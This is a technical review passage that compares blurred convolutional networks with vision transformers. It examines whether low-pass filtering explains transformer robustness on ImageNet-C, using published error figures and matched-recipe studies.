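Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, compared the embedding layer of an ordinary CLIP model with that of FARE, a version fine-tuned to resist adversarial attacks. They took the Fourier transform of the embedding weights in both models and subtracted the amplitudes. Fine-tuning had strengthened the low frequencies and either weakened the high ones or left them unchanged. When they moved FARE's embedding layer into the ordinary model, accuracy under attack on Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects,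 rose from 0% to 55.0%. It rose to 80.7% when they also moved the attention module of the first block.

A fixed Gaussian filter in front of the ordinary model had a similar effect. On Caltech256, it raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 57.5% and lowered clean accuracy only from 88.1% to 87.3%. On satellite images, accuracy under attack rose to just 16.8%. These figures depend on whether the attacker takes the filter into account, because a low-frequency perturbation would pass through it. The attacks do not seem to have targeted each defended model separately, since TeCoA, another fine-tuned CLIP, lost only 1.4 points of average accuracy at an attack strength that reduced ordinary CLIP's accuracy to zero.

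The experiments by Nie and colleagues show that a transformer's embedding can become more low-pass when training rewards it. They don't show that ordinary training has this effect, since the ordinary CLIP model was the less low-pass of the two. The 55% also doesn't indicate how much error the embedding would prevent on Gaussian noise, because adversarial perturbations, unlike Gaussian noise, are tailored to a network.

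### Matching the input layers

A fair test of attention's filtering requires the same stem, patch size and resolution in the convolutional network and the transformer. For a comparison with DeiT-S, this means 16-pixel patches, images 224 pixels wide and no max pooling. The trained stems may still filter differently, because each network learns its own embedding weights. Computing $R$ for both stems shows whether they pass on similar amounts of noise. If they don't, both networks can use the same fixed embedding.

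The stem also limits where blur can be added. A ResNet with 16-pixel patches starts with a 14 by 14 grid and downsamples only once more, to 7 by 7. BlurPool would act just once, so most of the added blur has to come from layers that keep the resolution, such as smoothing layers.

Researchers should train the convolutional network with an ordinary stem and with a patch stem, each with and without blur. If blur lowers the error on noise only with the ordinary stem, it probably has the same effect as the patch embedding in a transformer. That would be evidence that low-pass filtering causes robustness, but not that attention does the filtering. If blur still helps after the patch stem, filtering between positions has a separate effect.

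The choice of stem also changes the share of the gap that a blur closes. In experiments by Wang, Bai and colleagues, ResNet-DW trails DeiT-S by 7.3 points with the ordinary stem and by 1.5 with 16-pixel patches. A blur that lowered ResNet-DW's error by one point would close 14% of the first gap and 67% of the second. The results should include both percentages and the size of each gap in points.

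The networks being compared need the same input normalisation, which subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP transformer on Pets with three common sets of constants. Accuracy on noisy images was 77.3% when they divided by 0.5, 70.2% with CLIP's own constants of about 0.27, and 58.4% with the usual ImageNet constants of about 0.225. They attribute this to smaller divisors making the network respond more strongly to pixel changes. That explanation is incomplete, because a smaller divisor amplifies the image as much as the noise, and the accuracy of an ordinary supervised transformer varied by only 1.3 points in the same test. Even so, normalisation changed CLIP's accuracy by 19 points without any change in filtering, which is enough to hide the effect of a blur layer.

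## Comparing blurred networks and transformers on equal terms

No study appears to have trained a plain convolutional network, a blurred one and a transformer with the same recipe and tested all three on ImageNet-C, but several compare two of the three. A rough estimate from their combined results is that blur closes between a tenth and a third of the robustness gap between a plain convolutional network and a small transformer, and at most 15% after subtracting general gains in accuracy. Other changes to convolutional networks close the whole gap without added blur.

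### Why published scores do not line up

The choice of transformer alone can halve the apparent effect of blur. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) lists an mCE of 76.7 for ResNet-50 and 62.0 for the transformer Swin-T. BlurPool's 73.4 would close 22% of that gap. It would close 12% of the gap to RVT-S, a transformer designed for robustness that scores 49.4 in the same table. It would close 11% of the gap to ViT-L/16, which has an mCE of 45.5 according to *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). ViT-L/16 is more than ten times as large as ResNet-50 and was pretrained on a bigger dataset.

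Training also changes the scores. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an mCE of 76.7 for ResNet-50 with the standard recipe and 66.5 with a modern one. That 10-point drop, without any change to the architecture, closes about two thirds of the gap to Swin-T. A modern recipe doesn't help every network this much, since MobileNetV2 stayed at 86. The same table lists ConvNeXt-B at 53.6, but *A ConvNet for the 2020s* reports 46.8, with almost the same clean accuracy (84.0% and 83.8%, respectively). The two papers probably used different trained weights.

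Even the preparation of test images affects measured accuracy. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, tested a large convolutional network, BiT-R152×4, with the usual resizing and cropping and again with the settings its software library recommends. Its accuracy on clean images rose from 78.2% to 84.5%.

The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) concludes that many early claims of transformer robustness came from comparing large, heavily pretrained transformers with smaller convolutional networks.

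The two main studies with matched recipes don't seem to divide their ImageNet-C errors by AlexNet's, although one of them labels its results "mCE". The other, by Wang, Bai and colleagues, lists 41.6 for ConvNeXt-T and 48.4 for Swin-T, while *A ConvNet for the 2020s* lists 53.2 and 62.0. The second figure for each model is 1.28 times the first, which is about what dividing by AlexNet's average error would produce. Subtracting an undivided score from BlurPool's mCE of 73.4 would therefore greatly exaggerate the gap. The comparisons below use average error in percentage points unless they say mCE.

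### ResNet-50 and DeiT-S with matched recipes

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, compared ResNet-50 (about 25 million parameters) with DeiT-S (about 22 million). They trained both on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs, and the two models reached nearly equal clean accuracy. They then trained ResNet-50 with the transformer's training recipe and searched for the recipe that suited ResNet-50 best. The last column of the table is the error on corrupted images minus the clean error.

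| Network | Epochs | Clean accuracy (%) | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error added by corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard recipe | 100 | 76.9 | 57.9 | 34.8 |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S recipe | 100 | 76.3 | 55.6 | 31.9 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 100 | 75.7 | 52.3 | 28.0 |
| DeiT-S | 100 | 76.8 | 48.0 | 24.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 300 | 78.1 | 50.3 | 28.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 300 | 80.2 | 45.8 | 26.0 |
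| DeiT-S | 300 | 79.9 | 42.8 | 22.7 |

DeiT-S makes fewer errors on corrupted images than ResNet-50 under every training recipe. Bai and colleagues conclude that the transformer's architecture is responsible and that training has only subtle effects. Their ImageNet-C results support the first conclusion better than the second. The best recipe reduces the gap between the models from 9.9 to 4.3 points, so training accounts for more than half of it. With clean error subtracted, the gap falls by about two thirds, from 10.0 to 3.2 points.

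Training both networks with the same recipe can also favour one of them. AdamW, the optimiser that DeiT-S needs, raised ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-C from 56.9% to 59.3%. The best ResNet recipe keeps the older optimiser and uses only two of DeiT-S's three augmentations, RandAugment and Mixup, which blends pairs of images. Pinto and colleagues object instead that the 100-epoch schedule and missing regularisation hold DeiT-S back. With 300 epochs, its clean accuracy rises by 3 points. On corrupted images, it then leads ResNet-50 by 7.5 points and ResNet-101, which has twice as many parameters as DeiT-S but about the same clean accuracy, by 3.0. A fair comparison therefore has to specify whether it matches the recipe, the size or the clean accuracy.

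The transformer's advantage did not extend to adversarial attacks. Bai and colleagues trained both networks on attacked images and tested them with AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks. ResNet-50 classified 26.4% of the attacked images correctly and DeiT-S 35.5%. Replacing ResNet-50's ReLU with GELU, the smoother function that DeiT-S uses, raised its accuracy to 35.5% as well. Under an attack that places textured patches on the image, DeiT-S had 47.7% accuracy and an ordinary ResNet-50 19.7%. Training with RandAugment and CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, raised ResNet-50 to 52.4%. These results don't show whether the low-pass account is right, because it concerns ordinary corruptions, not perturbations optimised against a network.

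Bai and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage on corrupted images to "self-attention-like architectures". DeiT-S and ResNet-50 also differ in their stems, normalisation and number of activation layers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of attention. Training a ResNet-50 to copy the predictions of DeiT-S lowered its error only from 55.6% to 54.2%. This suggests that the advantage comes from the architecture, but it could come from the patch stem just as well as from attention. Bai and colleagues also built a hybrid that feeds the output of a ResNet-18 into a small DeiT. They report that it beats ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A (unusually difficult photographs) and Stylized-ImageNet, but claim no gain on ImageNet-C.

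### Convolutional networks that match transformers without added blur

ConvNeXt borrows many design choices from transformers but has no attention. Pinto and colleagues compared it with ViT and Swin, pretraining all of them on ImageNet-21k, each with its own training recipe. On ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, ConvNeXt-B reached 62.5% accuracy, Swin-B 59.6% and ViT-B/16 43.2%. Among the larger versions, Swin was slightly ahead on ImageNet-A and ConvNeXt on ImageNet-R. They found no clear winner overall. Their results show that ConvNeXt can handle unusual images but not whether it resists noise, because they did not test ImageNet-C.

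They also measured how much each model relies on shape, which Park and Kim link to transformers' resistance to high-frequency noise. On images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, ConvNeXt-B classified by shape 30.6% of the time, ViT-B/16 30.8% and Swin-B 27.0%. ViT-L/16 reached 47.2%, so reliance on shape seems to depend more on the model and its size than on attention.

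The ImageNet-C scores in *A ConvNet for the 2020s* provide a closer comparison. Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T both start with 4-pixel patches, use the same four grid sizes and need about the same amount of computation. Both mix information within areas of 7 by 7 positions, but Swin-T uses attention, which averages with positive weights, while ConvNeXt-T uses a convolution, whose weights can be negative. ConvNeXt-T has the lower (better) mCE, 53.2 against 62.0 for Swin-T. At the next larger size tested, ConvNeXt-B scores 46.8 and Swin-B 54.4. Clean accuracy differs by less than a point in both pairs. If averaging with positive weights were the main source of robustness, Swin should do better. But attention is not the only difference between the models. Their training recipes are similar but not identical, and ConvNeXt-T has more blocks than Swin-T (18 against 12), with fewer normalisation layers in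 each.

Wang, Bai and colleagues provide the best-controlled evidence, because they trained all their small networks with the same 300-epoch DeiT recipe. They used the patch stems discussed earlier, enlarged the kernels of the depth-wise convolutions from 3×3 to as much as 13×13, and kept only one activation layer and one normalisation layer per block instead of three of each. The four networks with all three changes had errors of 40.9% to 42.3% on ImageNet-C, compared with 42.8% for DeiT-S. When the training was repeated with three random seeds, their average errors were 41.2% to 41.9%.

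These four networks had clean accuracies of 79.0% to 79.9%, and DeiT-S had 79.8%, so better general accuracy doesn't explain the result. Wang, Bai and colleagues chose where to keep the remaining layers partly by looking at robustness scores, which may make the final networks look slightly better than they are. They also built larger versions, three of which had errors of about 35%, compared with 37.9% for DeiT-B. That comparison is less well matched, because the larger convolutional networks used ConvNeXt's recipe.

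If convolutional networks can match the robustness of transformers without an added blur layer, that layer is not necessary for such robustness. Blur could still be sufficient, and low-pass filtering could still explain why transformers are robust, since two designs can reach the same score in different ways. Supporters of the low-pass account could also argue that the successful convolutional networks already contain layers that act as low-pass filters but are not called that.

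### Do large kernels and patch stems filter noise?

A 16×16-pixel patch can average 256 pixels, and an 11×11 kernel can average 121 positions, so both could remove a lot of noise. If they do the same job, adding one should help less when the network already has the other. The results of Wang, Bai and colleagues can be used to check this. The table shows percentage errors on ImageNet-C for their networks with the reduced number of activation and normalisation layers. The larger kernels are 11×11, except in ResNet-Inverted-DW, where they are 7×7.

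| Network | Ordinary stem, 3×3 kernels | Ordinary stem, larger kernels | 16-pixel patches, 3×3 kernels | 16-pixel patches, larger kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-DW | 49.3 | 45.2 | 43.0 | 42.3 |
| ResNet-Inverted-DW | 47.0 | 46.7 | 41.7 | 42.1 |
| ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW | 45.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 40.9 |
| ResNet-Down-Inverted-DW | 46.4 | 43.6 | 40.7 | 41.6 |

Larger kernels lower the error by an average of 2.3 points with an ordinary stem, but the average change is zero with 16-pixel patches. This is consistent with larger kernels and patches removing the same noise, but also with the simpler explanation that both widen the area of the image that the network processes at once. After a 16-pixel patch stem, a 3×3 kernel already covers 48 by 48 pixels, so there is less to gain from a larger one.

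Chen and colleagues studied much larger kernels in RepLKNet, a convolutional network with kernels up to 31×31. They replaced all the large kernels with 3×3 ones and retrained the network with the same augmentation and schedule. Accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity fell from 49.2% to 39.1%. Random noise at a frequency of 0.7π reduced accuracy by 5.0 points for the large-kernel network, 10.6 for the small-kernel network, and 6.6 for ViT-B, a transformer.

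Low-pass filtering would produce the smaller loss at 0.7π. Feature maps give some further support, because their variance stays low through roughly the first 40% of the layers in RepLKNet but is large from the start in ResNet and ViT. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with wider stem kernels on five small datasets, and its accuracy under Gaussian noise improved.

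Other results from RepLKNet are harder to explain by filtering. Its accuracy fell by at most 6 points under noise in any band from 0.1π to 0.8π. Unlike the transformer, it was not especially vulnerable at low frequencies, where a low-pass filter should give little protection. When Chen and colleagues blacked out half of the foreground information in an image, accuracy fell by 25 points with large kernels and 62 points with small ones. Blur can't restore missing parts of an object, so large kernels probably help by combining evidence from distant parts of the image.

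Kernel size is also a poor predictor of robustness across designs. In the same tests, ConvNeXt-B, with 7×7 kernels, classified 53.2% of the severely corrupted images correctly, 4 points more than RepLKNet. Chen and colleagues instead emphasise RepLKNet's lower mCE, 36.5 compared with 45.5 for ViT-L/16. But at the highest severity, ViT-L classified 49.9% of images correctly, slightly more than RepLKNet. The two measures cover different severities and sets of corruptions, but RepLKNet leads by 9 points on one and has no lead on the other, which suggests that the mCE comparison overstates its advantage.

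*Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) reports that both ViT and MLP-Mixer tend to be more robust to corruption than convolutional networks of similar clean accuracy. MLP-Mixer cuts the image into patches as ViT does, but it has no attention or large convolutions and mixes the patches with fixed learned weights that can be positive or negative. ViT-B/16 classified 58.9% of ImageNet-C images correctly and a ResNet-50 52.0%, with clean accuracy of 81.4% and 81.2%. Pretraining differed between these models, so we can't tell from these results how much the patches contribute.

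The most direct way to test the reply is to look at the trained kernels. A depth-wise kernel is a single two-dimensional filter, so its Fourier transform shows whether it weakens high frequencies. Chen and colleagues instead measured the average distance of a kernel's weights from its centre, and found that some early kernels act locally and others over long distances. Their measure uses the absolute size of each weight, so a blur and an edge detector can get the same value.

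Yang and colleagues' experiment on stem filters could be extended in the same way. They ranked the first-layer filters of a pretrained ResNet-18 by how much a given corruption changed their outputs. They then switched off either the more stable or the less stable half and retrained the final classifier on clean images. Corruption reduced accuracy less when the more stable half remained. They did not report the filters' frequency responses. Finding that the filters stable under Gaussian noise are low-pass, and that those stable under fog are not, would support the reply.

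### The share of the gap closed

Let $E_{\text{plain}}$, $E_{\text{blur}}$ and $E_{\text{trans}}$ be the errors of a plain convolutional network, the same network with blur and a transformer. The share of the gap closed is

$$S=\frac{E_{\text{plain}}-E_{\text{blur}}}{E_{\text{plain}}-E_{\text{trans}}}.$$

All three errors must use the same scale, either mCE or average error, and the two scales give slightly different shares. Replacing each error $E$ with $E-E_{\text{clean}}$ corrects for clean accuracy. For noise alone, $E$ is the average over Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.

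We have no study of all three networks, so any value of $S$ has to combine sources. In the next table, the effect of blur comes from Zhang and from Vasconcelos and colleagues, and the gap to DeiT-S comes from Bai and colleagues. Each row uses whichever of Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50s was trained with augmentation closest to the blurred network's. The training recipes still differ within every row, so the percentages are rough estimates.

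| Blur | Augmentation of the ResNet-50 that sets the gap | Fall in error (points) | Gap to DeiT-S (points) | Share closed | Share after subtracting clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlurPool, longest kernel | None | 2.4 | 9.9 | 24% | 15% |
| Filters in three positions | None | 1.0 | 9.9 | 10% | 0% |
| Filters in three positions, with RandAugment | RandAugment and Mixup | 1.4 | 4.3 | 33% | 6% |

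The last row is the best match, because the ResNet-50 and DeiT-S both had strong augmentation and the filters were tested on an augmented network. Its 33% is the largest share in the table mostly because the gap is small. The filters lowered error on corrupted images by 1.4 points and clean error by 1.2, which leaves 0.2 points of extra robustness out of a gap of 3.2. When ResNet-50 uses the complete DeiT-S recipe, a gap of 7.6 points remains, and the filters' improvement equals 18% of it, or 3% after the correction.

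The 9.9-point gap in the first two rows includes the 5.6 points that Bai and colleagues removed by changing the training recipe. A transformer's filtering can't be responsible for that part. Using the smaller gap of 4.3 points would raise BlurPool's share to 56%, but only if BlurPool helps an augmented ResNet as much as an ordinary one. This is doubtful for noise, because the filters' benefit there disappeared when they were tested with RandAugment.

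That result also gives the best available estimate for noise alone. None of the matched studies lists a transformer's error on each corruption, so the size of the gap on noise is unknown. But if the transformer does better on noise, a blur that leaves the error on noise unchanged closes none of that gap.

BlurPool reduced noise error in an unaugmented network by 4.4 points. That would close 44% of the gap with DeiT-S if DeiT-S's noise error were 10 points lower than the original network's, or 22% if it were 20 points lower. The size of this gap is the figure most worth measuring, because the low-pass account applies most directly to noise. Measuring it would only require testing existing models on each corruption separately.

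Small gaps make $S$ unreliable. In the repeated runs by Wang, Bai and colleagues, error on ImageNet-C had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.6 points. If the standard deviation is 0.4, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of nearly 0.6, which is large compared with a blur effect of one point. Averaging five runs of each network would reduce this to about 0.25. Results should therefore include the numerator and denominator of $S$ in points, with their uncertainty.

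Subtracting clean error is simple, but it assumes that a point of clean error always adds one point of error on corrupted images. Comparing networks with the same clean accuracy avoids that assumption. ResNet-101 and DeiT-S are a good pair, with 80.2% and 79.9% clean accuracy and a gap of 3.0 points on ImageNet-C. Matching accuracy requires a larger convolutional network, so a study could report both comparisons.

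### What full, partial and no closure would show

Suppose adding blur to a convolutional network lowers its error on all three noises to the transformer's level, while its errors on fog and contrast stay the same. If the two models share a training recipe and have about the same clean accuracy, this would be strong evidence that low-pass filtering is enough to explain the transformer's lead on noise. The blur would also have to be about as strong as the transformer's own filtering, because a much stronger blur might reach the same error by removing noise that the transformer lets through. Even then, the result would not show that attention does the filtering, because the patch stem could do it instead.

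If blurring closed the whole robustness gap with transformers on all 15 corruptions, the result would fit the low-pass account less well than if it closed the gap only on noise. Gains on fog as large as those on noise would instead suggest that blurring helps by reducing aliasing, by making training easier or through the voting effect.

When blur closes only part of the gap, the result is harder to interpret, because the share closed does not divide the gap into separate causes. In ResNet-DW, larger kernels lowered the error by 4.1 points with an ordinary stem but by only 0.7 points with 16-pixel patches. Kernels would therefore seem to explain much more of the gap if they were tested before patches than after. Similarly, if blur closes 30% of a gap, filtering may still explain some or all of the other 70%, because the network may already contain some filtering or the added blur may be too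 weak. Testing several blur strengths, with and without a patch stem, would narrow these possibilities. If the share closed stops growing even though the blurred network filters as much as the transformer, the rest of the gap probably has another cause.

If blur closes none of the gap in noise robustness, that is strong evidence against the low-pass account only when the blurred network's Δ log amplitude and the noise left in its feature maps have both reached the transformer's level. Vasconcelos and colleagues combined anti-aliasing filters with RandAugment and found that the filters did not improve results on noise, but nobody appears to have checked whether the filtered networks met both conditions. Their result is therefore evidence against anti-aliasing filters as a way to reach transformer-level robustness to noise, but not yet against stronger or earlier blur.

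## Changing the filtering inside transformers

Adding blur to a convolutional network tests whether filtering can make it as robust as a transformer. The reverse test changes the filtering inside the transformer. If attention makes the transformer robust to noise by removing high frequencies, restoring them should raise its corruption error, especially on Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. More filtering should lower the error, or leave it unchanged if attention already removes most of the noise. The stem, patch size and training recipe can stay the same, which avoids most of the problems of matching a transformer to a convolutional network.

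None of the available experiments runs this test cleanly. The methods that directly rescale high frequencies have results mainly on uncorrupted images. Adversarial training lowers mCE by 3 to 5 points, but it also changes the training data. Adding a smoothing module lowers mCE by 0.9 points, about as much as the accompanying gain in clean accuracy would explain.

### Rescaling the high frequencies

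Wang and colleagues, who proved that endlessly repeated attention leaves only a flat signal, also designed two remedies. The first, AttnScale, splits the attention matrix $A$ for $n$ tokens into a uniform average and a remainder, and rescales the remainder:

$$\hat A=\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}+(1+\omega)\left(A-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}\right).$$

Each head in each layer has its own ω, which starts at 0 and changes during training. In the earlier two-token example, attention shrank the difference between the tokens to 0.8 times its original size. With ω = 0.25, the difference would keep its original size, and with ω = 0.5, it would grow to 1.2 times that size. The attention weights would then be 1.1 and −0.1, so AttnScale can produce negative weights, which a softmax cannot produce.

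The second remedy, FeatScale, rescales the output of the attention layer. In each channel, it multiplies the mean over all tokens by one learned factor and the deviations from that mean by another. Like the theorem, both methods treat everything except the mean as high frequency.

AttnScale raised the clean ImageNet accuracy of DeiT-S from 79.8% to 80.7%, and FeatScale raised it to 80.9%. The gains were 0.4 to 0.8 points in a deeper DeiT-S and two other transformers. Wang and colleagues used ordinary ImageNet images, so these experiments don't measure how either method affects corruption error.

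A larger ω may not make a transformer more sensitive to noise. Suppose four tokens show the same part of an image, attention averages them equally, and each carries independent noise with variance σ². If the part they share has amplitude 1, then after the residual connection it has amplitude 2 and the noise has variance 1.75σ². With ω = 0.5, the amplitude is 2.5 and the noise variance is 2.31σ², ignoring the tiny contribution of the average over all tokens. Relative to the signal's power, the noise falls from 0.44σ² to 0.37σ², because AttnScale strengthens the averaged copy of the tokens relative to the noisy copy in the residual connection. A reverse test therefore has to measure the noise in the feature maps as well as their high frequencies.

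AttnScale would still be convenient for such a test, because one can change ω by hand in a trained transformer. At ω = −1, attention becomes a uniform average, and raising ω from there restores more of the differences between tokens. Small changes would be the most informative, as with a blur added only at test time.

Nguyen, Nguyen and Baraniuk (2023), in *Mitigating Over-smoothing in Transformers via Regularized Nonlocal Functionals*, make the link between attention and noise removal explicit. They start from a standard approach to image denoising, which looks for a clean signal $u$ close to a noisy one $f$ by minimising

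$$\tfrac12\iint\lVert u(x)-u(y)\rVert^2\,k(x,y)\,dx\,dy+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\int\lVert u(x)-f(x)\rVert^2\,dx .$$

The first term penalises differences between positions that are similar under $k$, and the second keeps the result close to the input. One gradient step on the first term alone, with a suitable step size, replaces each value with a weighted average. This is self-attention with identical queries and keys. Nguyen and colleagues then substitute separate queries to get ordinary attention, but the derivation does not justify this step.

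Their method, NeuTRENO, restores the second term to keep the tokens more distinct. In an ordinary DeiT, the average cosine similarity between tokens reaches about 0.9 in the last two layers. If attention is a denoiser, a larger λ should bring back noise along with detail, and corruption error should rise. The paper's highlighted experiments, on image classification, image segmentation and language modelling, mainly test whether the extra detail is useful.

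*Frequency-Dynamic Attention Modulation for Dense Prediction* (Chen, Gu and Fu, 2025) gives the network finer control. For each position, the method subtracts the attention filter from one that passes every frequency, which leaves a high-pass filter. It then mixes this high-pass filter with the original attention filter, using weights predicted from the image. A second component divides the spectrum of the feature map into bands and rescales each one. This component is better suited to a reverse test than AttnScale because it could amplify the fastest variation between tokens without changing slow variation.

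Chen, Gu and Fu argue that stacked attention layers suppress every frequency above zero exponentially with depth. Their formula multiplies the frequency responses of successive layers, which is valid only if each layer applies the same filter at every position. But attention weights differ from token to token, and a single layer can even sharpen a signal. Their measurements also overstate how much high-frequency content a complete transformer loses, because they come from a stack of 12 attention layers with nothing in between.

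Dense prediction tasks, such as segmentation, need an answer for every part of an image. On the ADE20K segmentation dataset, a small DeiT scored 35.7 unmodified, 36.8 with AttnScale, 37.0 with FeatScale, 37.2 with NeuTRENO and 38.3 with the new method. The score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions, in percent. Segmentation needs sharp boundaries, so high frequencies help the score whether or not they make the network more vulnerable to noise, and these results can't replace a test on ImageNet-C.

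### Adversarial training on high frequencies

Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components*, took a different route and changed the training images. They had first compared ViT-B with ResNets trained with the same augmentation. ViT-B was more accurate on images that kept only their low frequencies, and less accurate on images that kept only their high ones. To make transformers use fine detail better, they perturbed the high frequencies of training images and minimised

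$$L(x,y)+\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\Big[\alpha L\big(x+\mathcal M_h(\delta),y\big)+\beta L_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(x+\mathcal M_h(\delta),x\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal M_h$ keeps only the high frequencies of the perturbation $\delta$, and ε limits each pixel's change to 2/255 of the brightness range. The first term is the usual loss on the clean image $x$ with label $y$. The other two penalise wrong answers on the perturbed image and disagreement between the two predictions. Training used these perturbations for 200 epochs and only clean images for the last 100.

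High-frequency perturbations raised ViT-B's clean accuracy from 82.0% to 83.0%, while low-frequency ones lowered it to 81.9%. Perturbations with no frequency limit raised it slightly more, to 83.2%, so Bai, Yuan and colleagues used those in their final method, HAT. All their ImageNet-C results come from HAT, and they report only clean accuracy for the high-frequency version. VOLO, in the last two rows, is a transformer with an added layer for fine local detail.

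| Model | Clean error (%) | With HAT | mCE | With HAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 27.8 | 26.7 | 70.0 | 66.8 |
| ViT-S | 19.9 | 19.1 | 53.3 | 49.7 |
| ViT-B | 18.0 | 16.8 | 46.4 | 42.2 |
| Swin-T | 18.8 | 18.0 | 58.0 | 53.9 |
| Swin-S | 17.0 | 16.7 | 51.8 | 48.6 |
| Swin-B | 16.5 | 16.0 | 51.7 | 46.9 |
| VOLO-D1 | 15.8 | 15.5 | 46.8 | 43.7 |
| VOLO-D5 | 13.9 | 13.7 | 41.8 | 38.4 |

The gains in robustness are larger than the gains in clean accuracy. Dividing the changes in mCE by 1.28, the approximate ratio between mCE and average error, gives reductions in average error of 2.4 to 3.8 points on corrupted images. Clean error fell by only 0.2 to 1.2 points. Longer training doesn't explain the gain in clean accuracy, since ViT-B reached only 82.4% with ordinary training that used as much computation as HAT.

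HAT does not isolate filtering, so it is not a clear test of the low-pass account, even though the transformers made better use of high frequencies and became more robust. It trains the network on images with small disturbances and rewards it for giving the same answer, which could improve robustness to noise without changing attention. Yin and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on Gaussian noise by almost 25 points just by training on noisy images. HAT also raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 by 0.4 points, so it does more than compensate for a weakness of attention. Bai, Yuan and colleagues did not report how much the attention layers filtered before and after training.

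Even the high-frequency version would be an awkward test of attention. With the filter size used, the perturbations contain only pixel frequencies above about 0.96π along at least one axis. Once the image is split into 16-pixel patches, such a wave varies across tokens at a frequency between 0 and 0.57π along that axis. These high pixel frequencies therefore reach attention as slow or moderate variation, which attention may largely let through.

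Their sensitivity test has a similar problem of scale. They added one wave at a time to the test images and found that plain ViT-B was highly sensitive to high-frequency waves, and that HAT made it less so. Their map covers only the central 63 by 63 frequencies, which reach about 0.28π along each axis, whereas Park and Kim count frequencies as high from 0.3π upwards. Most of the waves that ViT-B was sensitive to would therefore count as low-frequency in Park and Kim's test, so the result does not necessarily contradict Park and Kim's finding that transformers resist high-frequency noise.

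### Adding a blur to attention

Qian, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Blending Anti-Aliasing into Vision Transformer*, made the opposite change. They regard cutting an image into patches as coarse sampling that causes aliasing, and try to reduce its effects with an Aliasing Reduction Module. The module arranges the output of an attention layer as an image, filters each channel and applies batch normalisation before the residual connection.

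A fixed Gaussian blur in this module raised Swin-T's clean accuracy from 81.2% to 81.5%. The final design reached 82.0% by mixing eight fixed filters, using weights predicted from the features. Most of the filters are Gaussian blurs, but a few are differences between two Gaussians, which preserve edges, so the mixture may not be a low-pass filter for every image. Batch normalisation accounts for 0.3 points of the total 0.8-point gain, so filtering explains only part of it.

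The module's position matters more than the choice of filter.

| Position of the module | DeiT-S clean accuracy (%) | Swin-T clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8 | 81.2 |
| After the patch embedding | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| After attention | 80.7 | 82.0 |
| After the residual sum | 78.1 | 79.8 |

If the filter comes right after attention, the residual connection still carries an unfiltered copy of every token, whereas filtering after the residual sum leaves no such copy and permanently removes detail. The position that improves clean accuracy is therefore also the one that lets the most noise bypass the filter. Qian and colleagues give no corruption error for the other positions, although filtering after the residual sum would be a stronger test of extra filtering. They also found that the module works best in early layers. Swin-T reached 82.0% accuracy with the module in only the first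 of its four stages and 81.3% with it in all four.

On ImageNet-C, the module lowered Swin-T's mCE from 60.7 to 59.8. The table gives the average corruption error for each group, next to the published ResNet-50 figures from the BlurPool comparison.

| | Published ResNet-50 | Swin-T | Swin-T with module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 81.7 | 53.7 | 52.9 |
| Blur | 80.5 | 72.6 | 71.2 |
| Weather | 69.0 | 51.6 | 51.6 |
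| Digital | 77.5 | 63.2 | 61.9 |
| mCE | 76.7 | 60.7 | 59.8 |
| Clean error (%) | 23.9 | 18.8 | 18.0 |

The fall in mCE corresponds to about 0.7 points of average error, slightly less than the fall in clean error, so the module does not improve robustness beyond its general gain in accuracy. Its effect on noise is also slightly below its average effect. The largest gains are on pixelation (3.2 points), brightness and JPEG (2.6 each), while results on frost worsen by 4.3 points. If the extra filtering removed noise that remained after attention, results on the three noise corruptions should have improved most. The low-pass account is still possible, because attention may already have removed most of the noise that the module could remove.

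Swin-T handles JPEG compression and pixelation better than a ResNet-50 with BlurPool when both networks' error rates are divided by AlexNet's. Swin-T scores 64 against the ResNet's 72 on JPEG and 67 against 75 on pixelation, where lower is better. Qian and colleagues conclude the opposite from their full table, but that table mixes two scales. The ResNet row contains plain error rates, while the Swin rows must be relative to AlexNet, since their average equals the mCE.

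Swin-T leads the published ResNet-50 by 28 points on noise, more than on any other group of corruptions, as the low-pass account predicts. But it also leads by 26 points on contrast and 17 on fog, where removing high frequencies should not help. Architecture cannot explain the whole lead, because the two networks had different training recipes, and RandAugment alone cut a ResNet-50's corruption error on noise by 12 points.

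### When opposite changes both help

HAT, which promotes the use of high frequencies, and the smoothing module, which blurs the output of attention, both made Swin-T more robust. If both worked by changing how much the network filters, then filtering less than an ordinary Swin-T and filtering more would both have to improve robustness. The low-pass account gives no reason to expect this. More likely, at least one of the methods works in some other way, such as by improving training or exposing the network to perturbed images.

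The two results could be compatible if the methods help in different layers. The module smooths early layers, where Park and Kim found that attention raises high frequencies instead of removing them. Blurring there could remove noise, while restoring detail could help later layers. But the module has only a small effect on noise, which gives this explanation little support.

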